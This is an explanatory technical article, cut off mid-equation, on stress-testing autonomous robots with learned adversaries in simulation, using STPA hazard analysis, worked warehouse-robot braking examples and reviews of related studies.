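# Reinforcement-learning adversaries as stress tests for autonomous robots

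## How a learned adversary tests a robot

Reinforcement-learning stress testing finds dangerous faults in autonomous robots before they are deployed. Engineers run the robot's control software in a simulator and let a second program control disruptive conditions such as where a worker walks, how noisy a sensor is, and how late a message arrives. The second program learns by trial and error which of these conditions put the robot in a dangerous state. Researchers have applied versions of the method to aircraft collision-avoidance software, self-driving cars, and factory robots.

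The second program is the adversary. The robot and its control software are the system under test, which stays fixed while the adversary learns. A disturbance is any change the adversary is allowed to make to the sensor readings, the motors and brakes, the timing, the surroundings or the people nearby. Most disturbances are ordinary rather than malicious, such as dust on a lens or a worker who turns round without looking.

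### The control loop, and faults that stay hidden

A robot operates in a closed loop. Sensors measure the surroundings, a controller uses the measurements to choose a command, actuators (the motors and brakes) carry it out, and the sensors then measure the result. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a guide to hazard analysis for engineers, distinguishes between the controller's process model and its control algorithm. The process model is the controller's stored picture of the world, such as how fast the robot is moving and whether the path is clear. The control algorithm uses that picture to choose a command. If the picture is wrong, a flawless algorithm can still produce a dangerous command.

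A machine can crash even when all its parts work. According to the handbook, the Mars Polar Lander had sensors on its legs to detect touchdown, which was the software's cue to shut off the descent engines. The sensors also produced a false signal when the legs unfolded. The engineers knew about such noise, but the software requirements didn't mention it, perhaps because nobody expected the software to be running at that point. The software team had started it early to even out the load on the processor. The false signal caused the software to shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface.

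A made-up example, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, shows how much safety margin a warehouse robot has before a hidden fault causes a collision. The robot drives at 1.5 m/s toward a person standing still 2.0 m ahead. Its control loop takes 0.3 s to react, so the robot travels 1.5 × 0.3 = 0.45 m before braking. It then brakes at 1 m/s². The braking distance is the speed squared over twice the deceleration, which is 1.5² / (2 × 1) = 1.125 m. The robot travels 1.575 m in all and stops 0.425 m short of the person.

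A tester who repeats this run a thousand times gets 0.425 m every time. The result depends on a scanner that reports the distance correctly, a delay that stays at 0.3 s, a floor with normal grip and a person who does not move. *STPA Guide* (Berger, 2024), a manual from the Finnish research centre VTT, gives the example of a driverless vehicle that travels at 30 km/h in a closed area. That speed becomes unsafe when bad weather makes the road slippery and lengthens the braking distance, even though no component has failed. In the warehouse, a damp floor, a late scan and a step forward by the person would each use up part of the 0.425 m. A design flaw may show only when two or three of these coincide at a bad moment.

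A tester cannot try every combination of a simulated worker's movements. If the worker chooses among ten movements every second, a 30-second run has 10³⁰ variants, and random sampling mostly picks harmless ones. *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing* (Huck, Kaiser and colleagues, 2023) starts from the problem that some flaws appear only under critical conditions, which the tester usually does not know in advance.

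### Markov decision processes and reinforcement learning

Engineers describe the test as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of a series of decisions, so that a program can search for the conditions. The model has four parts. The state is a full description of the situation at one moment. The actions are the choices open to the decision-maker in that state. The transitions determine which state follows each state and action, either with certainty or with some probability. The reward is a number the decision-maker receives after each step.

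"Markov" means that the next state can depend only on the present state and action. The present state must therefore include anything from the past that still matters. For the warehouse robot, position and speed are not enough, because a brake command that left the controller 0.2 s ago has not yet reached the wheels. The state must also include the commands still on their way.

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for finding good decisions in such a process by trying them out. The learner follows a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each state. At first its actions are more or less arbitrary. It runs through the process many times, and the algorithm shifts the policy towards actions that led to more reward. Huck and colleagues write the aim as

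$$\text{maximise}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{k}\,r_{k}\right]\qquad\text{where}\quad s_{k+1}=\mathcal{M}(s_k,a_k).$$

Here $s_k$, $a_k$ and $r_k$ are the state, action and reward at step $k$, $\mathcal{M}$ is the transitions, $\pi$ is the policy, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the runs that the policy produces. The discount factor $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Because rewards add up over the run, the learner can accept a low reward now for a better position later. For example, it can make a worker walk away from the robot and then turn back into its path.

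Many of these algorithms are model-free, meaning they need only samples of what happens, not equations for $\mathcal{M}$. This makes them useful for testing robots whose controllers are too complicated for a formal proof or whose suppliers keep the code closed.

### The robot becomes part of the environment

In most robotics work, the robot is the learner. A warehouse robot, for example, might choose its speed and steering as actions and receive reward for each delivery. In an adversarial test, the adversary is the learner instead. Its actions are disturbances, and it receives more reward the closer it brings the robot to danger. The engineers freeze the robot's controller so that it reacts in a regular way, and they make it part of the environment's transitions, along with the simulated floor, walls and brakes.

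Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer's adaptive stress testing method looks for the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in failure. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes a single step of the test. The adversary chooses an action, the simulator carries it out and lets the system under test respond, and the simulator then returns how likely the disturbance was and whether a failure has occurred. The simulator must be able to reset to a starting state, advance by one step and check whether the run is over, but the rest of it can remain a black box.

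In one example, a car approaches a crosswalk from 35 m away at 11.2 m/s, while a pedestrian 2 m from the crosswalk walks towards it at 1 m/s. At every time step, the adversary sets the pedestrian's movement and the size and direction of the error in the car's sensors. It can therefore make the pedestrian step into the road just as the sensors misread the scene, a combination that a tester who varies one thing at a time would rarely find.

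Huck and colleagues describe the case closest to the warehouse. They tested a mobile robot that carries parts in a car factory. Ceiling cameras track the robot and the worker, and the controller predicts where the worker will go and plans around that. As a backup, laser scanners on the robot trigger a stop when something enters their field. The adversary was the simulated worker. At each step it chose a walking speed between 0 and 1.5 m/s and a turning rate of up to 90 degrees per second in either direction, and it controlled nothing else.

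The adversary tried to increase a risk score, while a separate safety specification classified each state as safe or unsafe. The specification counted every collision as unsafe except those in which the worker walked into a stationary robot or ran into a moving one from behind, since neither indicates a flaw in the robot. Without such exclusions, an adversary could fill its list of failures with accidents that no robot could avoid.

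Huck and colleagues tested every combination of three starting positions, three scanner settings and three ways of choosing the worker's movements, each with three random seeds. Each of the resulting 81 test runs had up to 20,000 attempts of at most 30 simulated seconds. One learned path took the worker through a gap between the scanner fields and into a collision. The better of the two learning variants produced more collisions than random sampling in 24 of 27 configurations, even though the researchers had helped the random worker by keeping it from walking into walls. The 27 configurations presumably count each seed separately, since there were only nine pairings of starting position and scanner setting. Huck and colleagues limit their claims to the one robot and one simulator they used.

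The factory study is evidence that adversarial testing speeds up the search for failures. Such testing does not guarantee that the worst case will be found, because a learner can settle on one kind of failure and never reach a worse one. *On the Adversarial Scenario-based Safety Testing of Robots* (2022) records a common belief that it provides both the speedup and the guarantee. Koren and colleagues acknowledge that their own method lacks this guarantee, and add that it needs accurate models of everyone in the scene.

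### Deciding what counts as danger: the four steps of STPA

A learner tries to maximize its reward using the actions available to it, so someone must first decide which states are dangerous and which disturbances are believable. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is one systematic way to make those decisions. Nancy Leveson at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published it in the early 2010s. STPA treats accidents as failures of control, which suits a robot built around a control loop. It has four steps.

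**Losses and hazards.** A loss is an outcome that the people responsible for the system want to prevent. For the warehouse robot, the losses might be injury to a person (L-1), damage to the robot or the stock (L-2) and a failed delivery (L-3). A hazard is a system state that leads to a loss under worst-case surrounding conditions. The main hazard here, H-1, is that the robot is moving towards a person with less room ahead than it needs to stop [L-1]. The person may still jump aside and avoid injury, but the robot's designers cannot control that. In the undisturbed run, the robot has 2.0 m ahead and needs 1.575 m to stop, so it stays clear of H-1 by 0.425 m.

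The hazard needs careful wording. In Berger's worked example, a driverless transport machine with a loaded mass of about 30 tonnes, the hazard is that the machine moves when people are nearby. This would be too broad for a robot that passes people all day, since Leveson and Thomas want hazards to be states that the system never has to enter to do its job. "Scanner failure" would also be wrong, because it names a cause inside one component, and an analyst who starts from it will overlook other causes of the same hazard.

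The analyst draws the system's control structure as a hierarchy of control loops, with commands pointing down and feedback pointing up. A shift supervisor sets priorities for the fleet software, the fleet software assigns routes to the robot's controller, and the controller commands the drive and the brakes. Scanner distances, wheel speeds and position reports travel back up. The diagram shows only that a command or a reading has a path, not that the command takes effect or that the reading is true.

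To find unsafe control actions, the analyst asks when each command would lead to a hazard. Leveson and Thomas allow four possibilities, which they call provably complete. Here they are for the brake command, with the person 2.0 m ahead.

| How the command is unsafe | Example [all lead to H-1] |
|---|---|
| Missing | The controller does not command braking while the person is in the robot's path. |
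| Wrong | The controller commands braking of only 0.7 m/s², so that the robot needs about 2.06 m. |
| Mistimed | The controller commands braking so late that less than 1.125 m remains when the brakes begin to act. |
| Wrong duration | The controller releases the brakes while the robot is still rolling towards the person. |

Each entry states the true situation. Reasons for the missing command, such as the controller's process model showing a clear path, belong in the last step.

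**Loss scenarios.** The analyst explains how each unsafe control action could occur, and how a correct command could fail to take effect. The brake command might be missing because the scanner's beam passes over a kneeling worker, the latest scan arrives late, or the software discards a sudden change in distance as noise. Or the controller might send the correct command on time, but the brakes respond slowly or the floor is wet. *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios* (Thomas, 2024), a tutorial by the handbook's co-author, makes the search more systematic. The analyst first asks whether the feedback was correct. If it was, the fault lies in how the controller handled it, and if not, the analyst traces the bad reading back to its source.

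This fourth step matters most for an adversary, because engineers use its list of causes to decide what the adversary should be able to disturb. Berger finds the step "rather vaguely" described in the handbook. Leveson and Thomas, who developed STPA, report that in all the comparisons made so far it found every scenario that older methods found, and more. Their summary does not show that any particular analysis is complete. If the analyst never thinks of the kneeling worker, the adversary will probably have no way to make the worker kneel, and then no amount of training will reveal that failure.

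STPA also depends on the adversary, because it is a qualitative worst-case method. It can establish that a late scan might cause a collision, but not how late the scan must be, or whether a slightly late scan and a slightly damp floor are enough together. A simulator with an adversary in it can address these questions about sequences and amounts.

### Testing, training and attacking

Some tests called "adversarial" involve no learning. *Adversarial Stress Testing of SPARK Humanoid Safety Filters* (2026) describes tests of the software layer that keeps a simulated humanoid robot from hitting obstacles. The experimenters added random error to the perceived distances, with a standard deviation between 0.02 and 0.10, and fed the filters data up to 10 simulation steps old. They set these levels by hand. Such a test shows how performance declines as conditions get worse, and it is easy to run and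 repeat. A learned adversary can also choose when to disturb the sensors, and may wait for the one half-second in which an error matters.

In a stress test only the adversary learns, whereas in training a robust controller the robot learns too. In *Risk Averse Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pan, Seita and colleagues (2019) trained a risk-averse driving controller against a risk-seeking adversary, and it crashed substantially less often than controllers trained without an adversary. A stress test instead produces a set of failures for one version of the software, so the system under test has to stay fixed. If it changed during the search, a failure found in the first hour might no longer exist by the last. *RL-STPA* (2026) also concerns training. It applies STPA to a drone whose flight controller is trained by reinforcement learning, and the countermeasures go back into that training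 until the remaining loss scenarios are acceptable.

An attacker works on a real robot in use, can reach only certain signals, and may need to succeed only once, whereas a tester works in a simulator, can restart it thousands of times, and wants to find many different failures and their causes. The same analysis can cover both. To include security in STPA, Leveson and Thomas also ask, for each loss scenario, whether somebody could inject, fake, alter or intercept the command or reading. A dirty lens and a forged signal can give the warehouse robot the same false distance, and the runs would be identical in the simulator. The repairs may differ, because a cleaning schedule doesn't prevent forgery.

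## Deriving the adversary from loss scenarios

Loss scenarios are written in words, but an adversary outputs numbers, so engineers have to translate a scenario before they can train an adversary on it. Much of the judgement in an adversarial test goes into this translation. For a scenario such as "the lidar reports the person too far away", engineers have to decide which signal the sentence refers to, how the adversary may change that signal, and how the simulator will detect the hazard.

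### From a sentence to a hazard test

A lidar scanner measures distance by timing reflected laser light. Suppose the warehouse robot's controller commands braking as soon as the reported distance to a person falls to 2.0 m. If the reported distance is correct, the robot stops within 1.575 m and keeps its margin of 0.425 m.

The signal is the distance that the lidar sends to the controller. The simplest disturbance is a constant error $b$:

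$$d_{\text{reported}} = d_{\text{true}} + b.$$

With an error of 0.5 m, the controller receives a reading of 2.0 m when the person is 1.5 m away. The robot needs another 0.075 m to stop, so it hits the person at about 0.39 m/s. Any constant error above 0.425 m causes a collision.

The simulator can check at every step for the hazard H-1, too little room ahead to stop:

$$v>0 \quad\text{and}\quad d_{\text{true}} < v\,t + \frac{v^{2}}{2a}.$$

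Here $v$ is the speed, $a$ is the braking deceleration, and $t$ is the time until the brakes act. The value of $t$ stays at 0.3 s until the controller commands braking, then counts down to zero. The check has to use the true distance, which is available to the simulator but not to the controller. With that distance, it detects the hazard 0.05 s before the controller commands braking. If it used the reported distance, it would miss the hazard even at impact, because every reading is half a metre too long.

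The same sentence covers several faults, and each one gives the adversary a different disturbance.

| Possible cause | What the controller receives | Amount that uses up the 0.425 m |
|---|---|---|
| The lidar is badly calibrated. | The true distance plus a constant error | 0.425 m |
| The scans arrive late. | A distance from a moment ago | 0.283 s of extra delay |
| The beam passes over a kneeling person. | The distance to the wall behind | 0.283 s without a reading of the person |

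These amounts apply when nothing else goes wrong. Together, an error of 0.2 m and an extra delay of 0.15 s also use up the whole margin, since 0.2 + 1.5 × 0.15 = 0.425. An analyst who looked at each fault separately might accept both, but an adversary that controls both signals can find the combination.

Real hazard analyses sometimes include the numbers needed for the check. *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Negri, 2026) presents an STPA of a warehouse robot at Amazon Robotics. The robot must always stay farther from any person than its braking distance. Its speed must not exceed 1.0 m/s within 2 m of a person, or 0.5 m/s within 1 m.

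An engineer could program these limits almost as they stand, but would first need to define "braking distance". It could mean the 1.125 m that the made-up robot travels with its brakes on, or the 1.575 m that includes its reaction time. With the shorter figure, the simulator would report the hazard up to 0.45 m too late. The robot also drives at 1.5 m/s when the person is 2 m away, which breaks the speed limit before the adversary does anything. The adversary would then be rewarded for a violation it didn't cause. Engineers should therefore run the simulation without the adversary first, and treat a failure there as a fault in the design or in the check.

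### Müller and colleagues' procedure

In *Situational Risk Assessment Design for Autonomous Mobile Robots*, Müller, Ghasemi and colleagues (2022) propose a general procedure for deriving adversaries from STPA. They tried it on a Robotino 3 Premium, a small wheeled robot that Festo sells for teaching and research. Their abstract outlines the procedure but gives no measurements, so it doesn't show how well the method works.

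Müller and colleagues aim to estimate risk while the robot is operating. A robot poses a different risk in an empty aisle than at a corner where three people are walking, even if its task is the same. They call this situational risk and estimate it with a digital twin, a simulation kept up to date with data from the real robot.

The procedure starts by using STPA to find the critical signals. A signal is critical if disturbing it leads to a loss under certain conditions. A lidar error of 0.5 m, for example, does no harm in an empty hall. Restricting the adversary to critical signals shrinks the search. If a robot has 20 signals and the adversary can raise, lower or leave each one, it has 3²⁰ options at every step, or about 3.5 billion. With four critical signals, it has 81.

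Müller and colleagues then divide the robot's information processing into four steps: sense, analyse, process and execute. They use the STPA results to find suitable adversaries and protagonists for each step, where protagonists are agents that try to compensate for the disturbances. The table uses some of the causes in Negri's analysis to show how this division could look in a warehouse. The causes are assigned to steps based only on the steps' names.

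| Step | Cause in Negri's analysis | What an adversary could disturb |
|---|---|---|
| Sense | A passing robot hides a person from the lidar for 67 ms. | The lidar distances |
| Analyse | Staff wear yellow vests, which do not match the software's training data. | The labels that the software gives to objects |
| Process | Fifty robots work where the designers planned for 20, and the delay grows from 22 to 180 ms. | The moment at which the controller sends a stop command |
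| Execute | Radio interference destroys an emergency-stop message. | The stop command on its way to the robot |

The numbers can help estimate how strong the disturbances should be. Negri's lidar scans 30 times a second, so a robot misses two scans during a 67 ms blind spot and moves 0.13 m at its top speed of 2.0 m/s. At the same speed, it moves 0.36 m during a 180 ms delay, compared with 0.04 m during the normal delay. Negri describes the framework as work in progress, so some of these figures may be assumptions rather than measurements.

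Müller and colleagues next analyse the critical signals statistically and derive a method for defining the agents' action spaces and rewards. For example, an engineer might log the lidar's errors for a month, find that nearly all are below 0.06 m, and let the adversary add errors up to that size. This keeps the disturbances realistic, but a log from normal operation may not include the rare fault that matters most, in which case the limits would be too narrow.

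More signals make the problem more complex, and Müller and colleagues measure this complexity by training effort. This metric is convenient because the agents have to be trained anyway, but it is ambiguous. Training may take long because the signals interact in complicated ways, the robot withstands most disturbances, or the learning algorithm's settings are poor. Two training times are comparable only if the algorithm and its settings stay the same.

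Finally, the adversaries and protagonists compete in the simulation, and the outcome gives the situational risk. Suppose the adversaries cause a collision in 30 of 1,000 runs at a busy corner and in 2 of 1,000 runs in an empty aisle. This would be a good reason for the robot to slow down at the corner. It would not mean that the robot hits someone on 3 per cent of its real trips past the corner, because disturbances in a real warehouse aren't chosen to cause damage.

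The protagonists learn countermeasures during this test, whereas in some tests the robot stays fixed. The risk score therefore describes a robot that has those countermeasures, and it understates the risk if the real robot lacks them. The score is also too low if the protagonists simply learned faster than the adversaries, which could happen if the adversaries' task is harder to learn.

### An agent that plays the controller

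*STPA-RL* (Chang, Kwon and Kwon, 2024) also combines STPA with reinforcement learning, but its agent plays the controller instead of an adversary. (The similarity to the name of the RL-STPA drone study is a coincidence.) The agent controls a platform screen door, the barrier between a station platform and the track, and earns reward for safe commands. Chang and colleagues then run the trained agent and derive the loss scenarios from the runs that still end in a hazard.

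The model has 24 situations, which combine four door positions, three train states (stopped, ready to depart or moving) and whether the sensor detects an obstacle. In each situation, the agent can command the door to open or close, which gives 48 combinations of situation and command. The agent earns a reward for opening the door if the train has stopped or the sensor detects an obstacle, and for closing it otherwise. Exactly one command is therefore right in each situation, and half of the 48 combinations are hazardous.

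There are four hazards:

- H01: the door opens while the train is running.
- H02: the door closes on a person or object.
- H03: the door does not open after the train stops.
- H04: the door does not close as the train prepares to depart.

Chang and colleagues trained the agent for 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each and then ran it for another 1,000 episodes. They found 38 loss scenarios, each made up of the last safe step and the unsafe step after it. H02 accounts for 12 of the 24 hazardous combinations counted from the reward rule, more than any other hazard, but H04 occurred most often in the runs, at 38 per cent of all hazards. In one typical sequence, the door is opening for a stopped train while something stands in the doorway. The obstacle then clears and the train becomes ready to depart, but the agent commands the door to open again.

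Chang and colleagues want designers to use these frequencies to decide which hazards to deal with first, particularly when a new system has no accident record. That asks too much of them. The frequency of a hazard $h$ in such runs depends on two things:

$$f(h)\;\propto\;\sum_{s}\rho(s)\,\pi(a_{h}\mid s).$$

Here $\rho(s)$ is how often the agent gets into situation $s$, and $\pi(a_h\mid s)$ is the probability that it then picks the command $a_h$ that leads to the hazard. The first depends on how the programmers simulated trains and obstacles, which appear at random, and the second depends on how well the agent has learned, so neither describes a door in a real station.

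For example, the door should close when it is fully open, the train is ready to depart and nothing is in the way. Chang and colleagues report a frequency of 52 per cent for the wrong command in this situation, about what a coin toss would give. A real controller with fixed rules would give the same command every time, whether right or wrong. Their definitions class this error as an H04 hazard, so H04 may lead the list largely because the agent never learned this situation properly.

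Training an agent for safety also makes it worse at finding hazards. As the agent improves, it picks dangerous commands less often, and a perfect agent would produce no loss scenarios, even if every situation were one command away from a hazard. Chang and colleagues' agent still reached hazards because it kept choosing its commands partly at random. They attribute its average reward of only about 200, at 1 point per safe step, to this deliberate randomness.

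Accidents that require several mistakes are especially unlikely to occur by chance. If an agent independently makes each of three necessary mistakes with a probability of 2 per cent, the full sequence occurs about eight times in a million attempts. An adversary that earns reward for reaching the hazard becomes more likely to repeat the sequence each time it succeeds. Such sequences cannot appear in the screen-door study, because Chang and colleagues define a hazard trajectory as a series of safe commands followed by a single unsafe one.

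The runs also show little about why a real controller would issue a wrong command, for example because a sensor missed a bag in the doorway. The screen-door agent always knows the true state of the door, the train and the doorway, so its runs show only which situation came before the wrong command. There are only 48 combinations, so an engineer could write them all out in an afternoon.

Because the method needs no finished controller, it is useful early in a project, when Chang and colleagues recommend using it. It cannot stress-test a finished robot, because the learning agent would replace the software that the engineers want to test.

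### When the analysis is wrong or incomplete

Mistakes in the hazard analysis carry over into both methods. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the STPA results shape their simulated environment and can make it inaccurate. Their reward rule seems to contain such a mistake, because it rewards the agent for opening the door whenever the sensor detects an obstacle, even if the train is moving. Yet hazard H01 is that the door opens while the train is running, and their first safety constraint requires the door to stay closed while the train moves.

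One of Chang and colleagues' loss scenarios shows the conflict. The train is moving with its door closed when an obstacle appears, and the agent opens the door. They count this as the last safe step and place the hazard one step later, when the obstacle has gone and the agent commands the door to open again. Perhaps a door should open for somebody trapped between it and the train, but then the constraint needs an exception. More training would not have exposed the conflict, because the simulator treats the first command to open as correct.

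Missing a cause often does less damage than getting a hazard wrong, at least if the adversary acts on signals. Suppose the analysts of the warehouse robot considered a kneeling worker but not dark clothing, which reflects little laser light. The adversary can already remove a person from the lidar readings to simulate the kneeling worker. It can therefore still find the collision that dark clothing could cause, because the controller receives the same data in both cases.

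The test has a gap only where the forgotten cause affects a signal that the adversary cannot change, or affects it in a way that the adversary cannot copy. For example, an adversary that can only add a constant error cannot make a person disappear for 0.3 s. Engineers could reduce this risk by allowing a few generic disturbances on every signal, such as an error, a delay and a short dropout, whether or not the analysis contains a cause for them. This would make the search larger, and some of the failures it finds might have no physical explanation.

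Any hazard analysis is likely to have some gaps. International safety standards require one before a safety-critical machine enters service, but Huck and colleagues note that it often relies on human reasoning, expert knowledge and simple checklists. Innes, Ireland and colleagues (2023) point out in *Anticipating Accidents through Reasoned Simulation* that STPA is fairly informal and that its users have no automatic way to check for inconsistencies or false assumptions.

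Machine learning adds causes of failure that analysts tend to miss. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 31 studies that applied STPA to systems with learned components, such as self-driving cars, ships and mobile robots. It reports that 29 of them modelled only the system in operation, and two also modelled its development. A learned component can fail because of the data its developers collected or the way they trained it, and neither appears in a diagram of the finished robot. The yellow vests in Negri's analysis are a cause of this kind. No part of that robot is broken, and an adversary can find the failure only if it can change what people wear. The survey also suggests that few analysts went on to testing, since all 31 studies list safety requirements among their results but only four list test cases.

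Innes and colleagues propose a way to find some of the missing causes. Their example is a car whose doors should lock when it moves and unlock when it stands still. The controller detects movement indirectly, through pulses from wheel sensors, and locks the doors when pulses arrive.

They first prove, in formal logic, that this rule satisfies the requirement. The proof needs three assumptions, one of which is that the wheels turn if and only if the car is moving. They then propose searching a driving simulator for loss scenarios, which are conditions in which an assumption fails. For example, when a car slides on ice with locked wheels, it is moving but no pulses arrive, so the controller unlocks the doors.

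The proposal is a proof of concept with one simple system. It would suit an adversary well, because each written assumption is something the adversary should be able to break. For the warehouse robot, the list might include "the floor is dry" and "a person is tall enough for the lidar's beam to hit". Somebody still has to notice each assumption and write it down, and the simulator has to represent its failure. In a simulator without slippery floors, for example, the adversary could never break the assumption that the floor is dry.

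Even a complete analysis goes out of date when the robot changes. In *An Approach for Safeguarding Autonomous Mobile Robots Using Monitoring Tools*, Müller, Schinzel and colleagues (2021) used STPA to study industrial mobile robots that work slowly because they can monitor only a limited space. They then added an external monitoring tool that covers the blind spots and repeated the analysis. The risk in the original loss scenarios fell, but new ones appeared. Testing with an adversary built from the first analysis would probably have shown only the improvement, because the adversary would have had no means of disturbing the new tool.

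### Loss scenarios from language models

Analysts also miss causes because there are so many to write down. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, give the example of a small system with five components and 20 control actions. Each action can be unsafe in four ways, and each unsafe action can have four types of loss scenario. That makes up to 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios.

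They tested whether a large language model could do part of this work. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o, which newer models had long surpassed by 2026, a picture of the control structure of an aircraft's wheel brakes, a list of losses and hazards, and some examples. The model generated 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios, and annotators who knew STPA rated them.

| Rating | Unsafe control actions | Loss scenarios |
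|---|---|---|
| Correct and useful | 39 | 49 |
| Correct but useless | 6 | 1 |
| Incorrect | 5 | 0 |

The almost perfect result for loss scenarios includes 22 out of 50 that concern hazards from other systems, and the annotators rated all 22 correct and useful. The researchers took the list of hazards from a chapter of the *STPA Handbook* that also uses a satellite, a surveillance drone and a nuclear power plant as examples, and left in the hazards for those systems. One scenario generated for the wheel brakes was "Satellite communication error prevents scientific data collection."

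Raeisdanaei and colleagues defend these ratings by arguing that a loss scenario may link directly to a hazard without an unsafe control action. That is true, but a satellite is not part of an aircraft's brakes, and their own definition counts a scenario as incorrect if it does not pertain to the system or its environment. Without the 22, only 27 of the 50 scenarios remain as correct and useful.

Some of those 27 would still be of little use to an adversary. In another generated scenario, structural failure of a wing leads to loss of the airframe's integrity. The scenario specifies no signal, timing or condition, so an engineer could not turn it into a disturbance. The unsafe control actions received lower ratings but are more specific. In one, the controller brakes too late after the pilots abandon a takeoff. An engineer could test that by delaying the signal that reports the abandoned takeoff.

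Raeisdanaei and colleagues acknowledge further limits to the study. The handbook is public, so the model may have seen its examples in training. The case study is very small, and the annotators may have made mistakes. Earlier evaluations with older models were less favourable. As Raeisdanaei and colleagues summarise them, one found fewer than half of the outputs correct, another found about half correct, and a third judged the results unreliable without human intervention.

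For an adversary, the number of missing scenarios matters more, and the ratings don't measure it. Fifty correct scenarios may all describe the same familiar faults. A better experiment would take a thorough expert analysis, hide some of its scenarios from the model, and count how many the model produces.

A smaller experiment in the same study comes closer to this. Raeisdanaei and colleagues took 75 pairs of hazards and losses from the handbook's examples and used the model to identify which hazards could lead to which losses. It recovered every link that the handbook lists. It also proposed links that the handbook doesn't list, and these made up half of its proposals in the radiation therapy example.

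Some of those were omissions in the handbook. It did not link the unnecessary exposure of a non-patient to radiation with physical injury to a patient or non-patient, although the connection is plain. This is modest evidence that a model can help check a finished analysis for gaps, with an engineer deciding which of its proposals belong in the adversary's action space.

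## The disturbances an adversary may inject

Once a hazard analysis has identified the critical signals, engineers define the adversary's action space, which is the set of disturbances it can apply to those signals at each step, with their limits. The action space should include the faults that the robot could meet in use. It should exclude faults that could never occur, because engineers would learn nothing from the collisions they cause.

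A sensor fault changes what the controller receives, and an actuator fault changes how the robot carries out a command. Changes in the surroundings and people's behaviour do not alter the signals, but they can take away space or grip that the robot needs.

| Disturbance | What the adversary outputs | Where it enters the control loop | Physical fault it stands for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | A new error for each reading | Between sensor and controller | Dust, vibration, electrical interference |
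| Bias | One error for the whole run | Between sensor and controller | Bad calibration, a bent bracket |
| Dropout | Whether each reading arrives | Between sensor and controller | A blocked beam, a lost message |
| Delay | The age of the reading | Between sensor and controller | A busy network or processor |
| Lag | The time before a command takes effect | Between controller and actuator | A sticking valve or relay |
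| Weakness | The fraction of the commanded force that acts | At the actuator | Worn brakes, a low battery |
| Execution error | A difference between commanded and actual motion | In the joints or the drive | Loose gears, flexing parts |
| Wind | The strength and direction of a force | On the robot's body | A gust, a draught from a loading door |
| Friction | The grip of a patch of floor | Between wheels and floor | Water, oil, dust |
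| Obstacle | A position or a path | In the robot's surroundings | A pallet, a forklift |
| Person | A movement or another action | In the robot's surroundings | A worker who turns round or leans in |

### Sensor faults

Noise and bias both add an error to a reading, but noise can change more freely from one reading to the next. This freedom increases the harm an adversary can do far more than it increases the harm from random errors.

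Suppose the warehouse robot's lidar scans every 0.1 s with a random error whose standard deviation is 0.1 m. As the robot approaches the person at 1.5 m/s, it scans at true distances of 2.00, 1.85, 1.70 and 1.55 m. The controller brakes at the first reading of 2.0 m or less. The robot needs 1.575 m to stop, so it hits the person if the first three of these readings all exceed 2.0 m, which takes errors of more than 0, 0.15 and 0.30 m. With independent, normally distributed errors, this happens on about one approach in 24,000. An adversary that can pick any error up to 0.31 m causes the collision every time.

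Those three errors hold the reported distance just above 2.0 m while the robot keeps moving. A frozen scanner would produce the same readings. An action space that engineers label "noise" can therefore contain faults they never meant to include.

The simulator creates a delay by storing recent readings and passing on an old one. At ten scans a second, a delay of 0.2 s means the controller receives the scan from two steps ago. If the adversary can change the delay at every step, it can make a newer scan arrive before an older one. Some networks deliver messages out of order, but a direct cable cannot, so engineers should rule this out for sensors connected that way.

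A search can pick the settings of a fault model instead of a new error at every step. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) does this with a tool called *FADE*, which injects camera and lidar faults into Apollo, an industrial self-driving system that combines both sensors, and looks for settings that lead to safety violations. FADE uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps the most successful settings and recombines them, rather than a learned adversary. The researchers found violations and confirmed the practical importance of their findings in physical experiments, but they counted violations without assessing their severity. Searching over settings keeps every disturbance close to a known fault, but an adversary that acts at every step can also time the fault to what the robot is doing.

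Where the adversary injects an error also matters, because a robot processes its readings in several stages. An error in the raw lidar scan has to get past the software that discards outliers. If the adversary instead changes a person's estimated position, it bypasses that software, and the test may report a collision that the real robot would have avoided. Errors can also do harm through interactions between software modules. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, surveyed sensor attacks on self-driving cars, ground robots and drones, identified 12 overlooked attack routes that exploit such interactions, and confirmed several of them in experiments.

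### Actuator faults

If the brake responds 0.2 s late, the warehouse robot travels an extra 1.5 m/s × 0.2 s = 0.3 m, the same distance as when a scan arrives 0.2 s late. The controller can detect the late brake because the wheel sensors show that the robot is not slowing down, and it could then trigger a second brake. When the scan is late, however, the controller has no sign that anything is wrong.

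Each further 10 per cent loss of braking force adds more to the braking distance than the last, because the distance is inversely proportional to the force. With 10 per cent less force, the robot needs 1.25 m to stop instead of 1.125 m, which uses up 0.125 m of its margin. A 20 per cent loss uses up 0.281 m, and a 30 per cent loss uses up 0.482 m and causes a collision.

Execution errors are harder to represent, because they depend on how the robot is moving and how it moved before. Lee, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Taming VLAs Under Robot Execution Errors*, built a simulation benchmark called RoboStress to reproduce them. It tests vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into the movements of a robot arm. RoboStress models four faults in each joint:

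- Friction resists the joint most strongly near standstill, so a small, slow command may barely move it.
- Gravity-compensation error arises because the controller cancels the arm's weight with estimated masses. If the estimates are wrong, or the arm carries an unknown load, part of the weight keeps pulling on the joint.
- Backlash is play between worn gears. When the motor reverses, it first has to cross the gap before the arm follows.
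- Compliance means that the joint gives under load like a damped spring, and may overshoot or swing when the load changes abruptly.

The simulator adds friction and gravity-compensation error to the joint's torque, and backlash and compliance to its position. The backlash model shows why history matters. If the gap allows the arm to deviate from the motor by up to $B$ in either direction, the arm's angle $q^{l}$ follows the motor's angle $q^{m}$ according to

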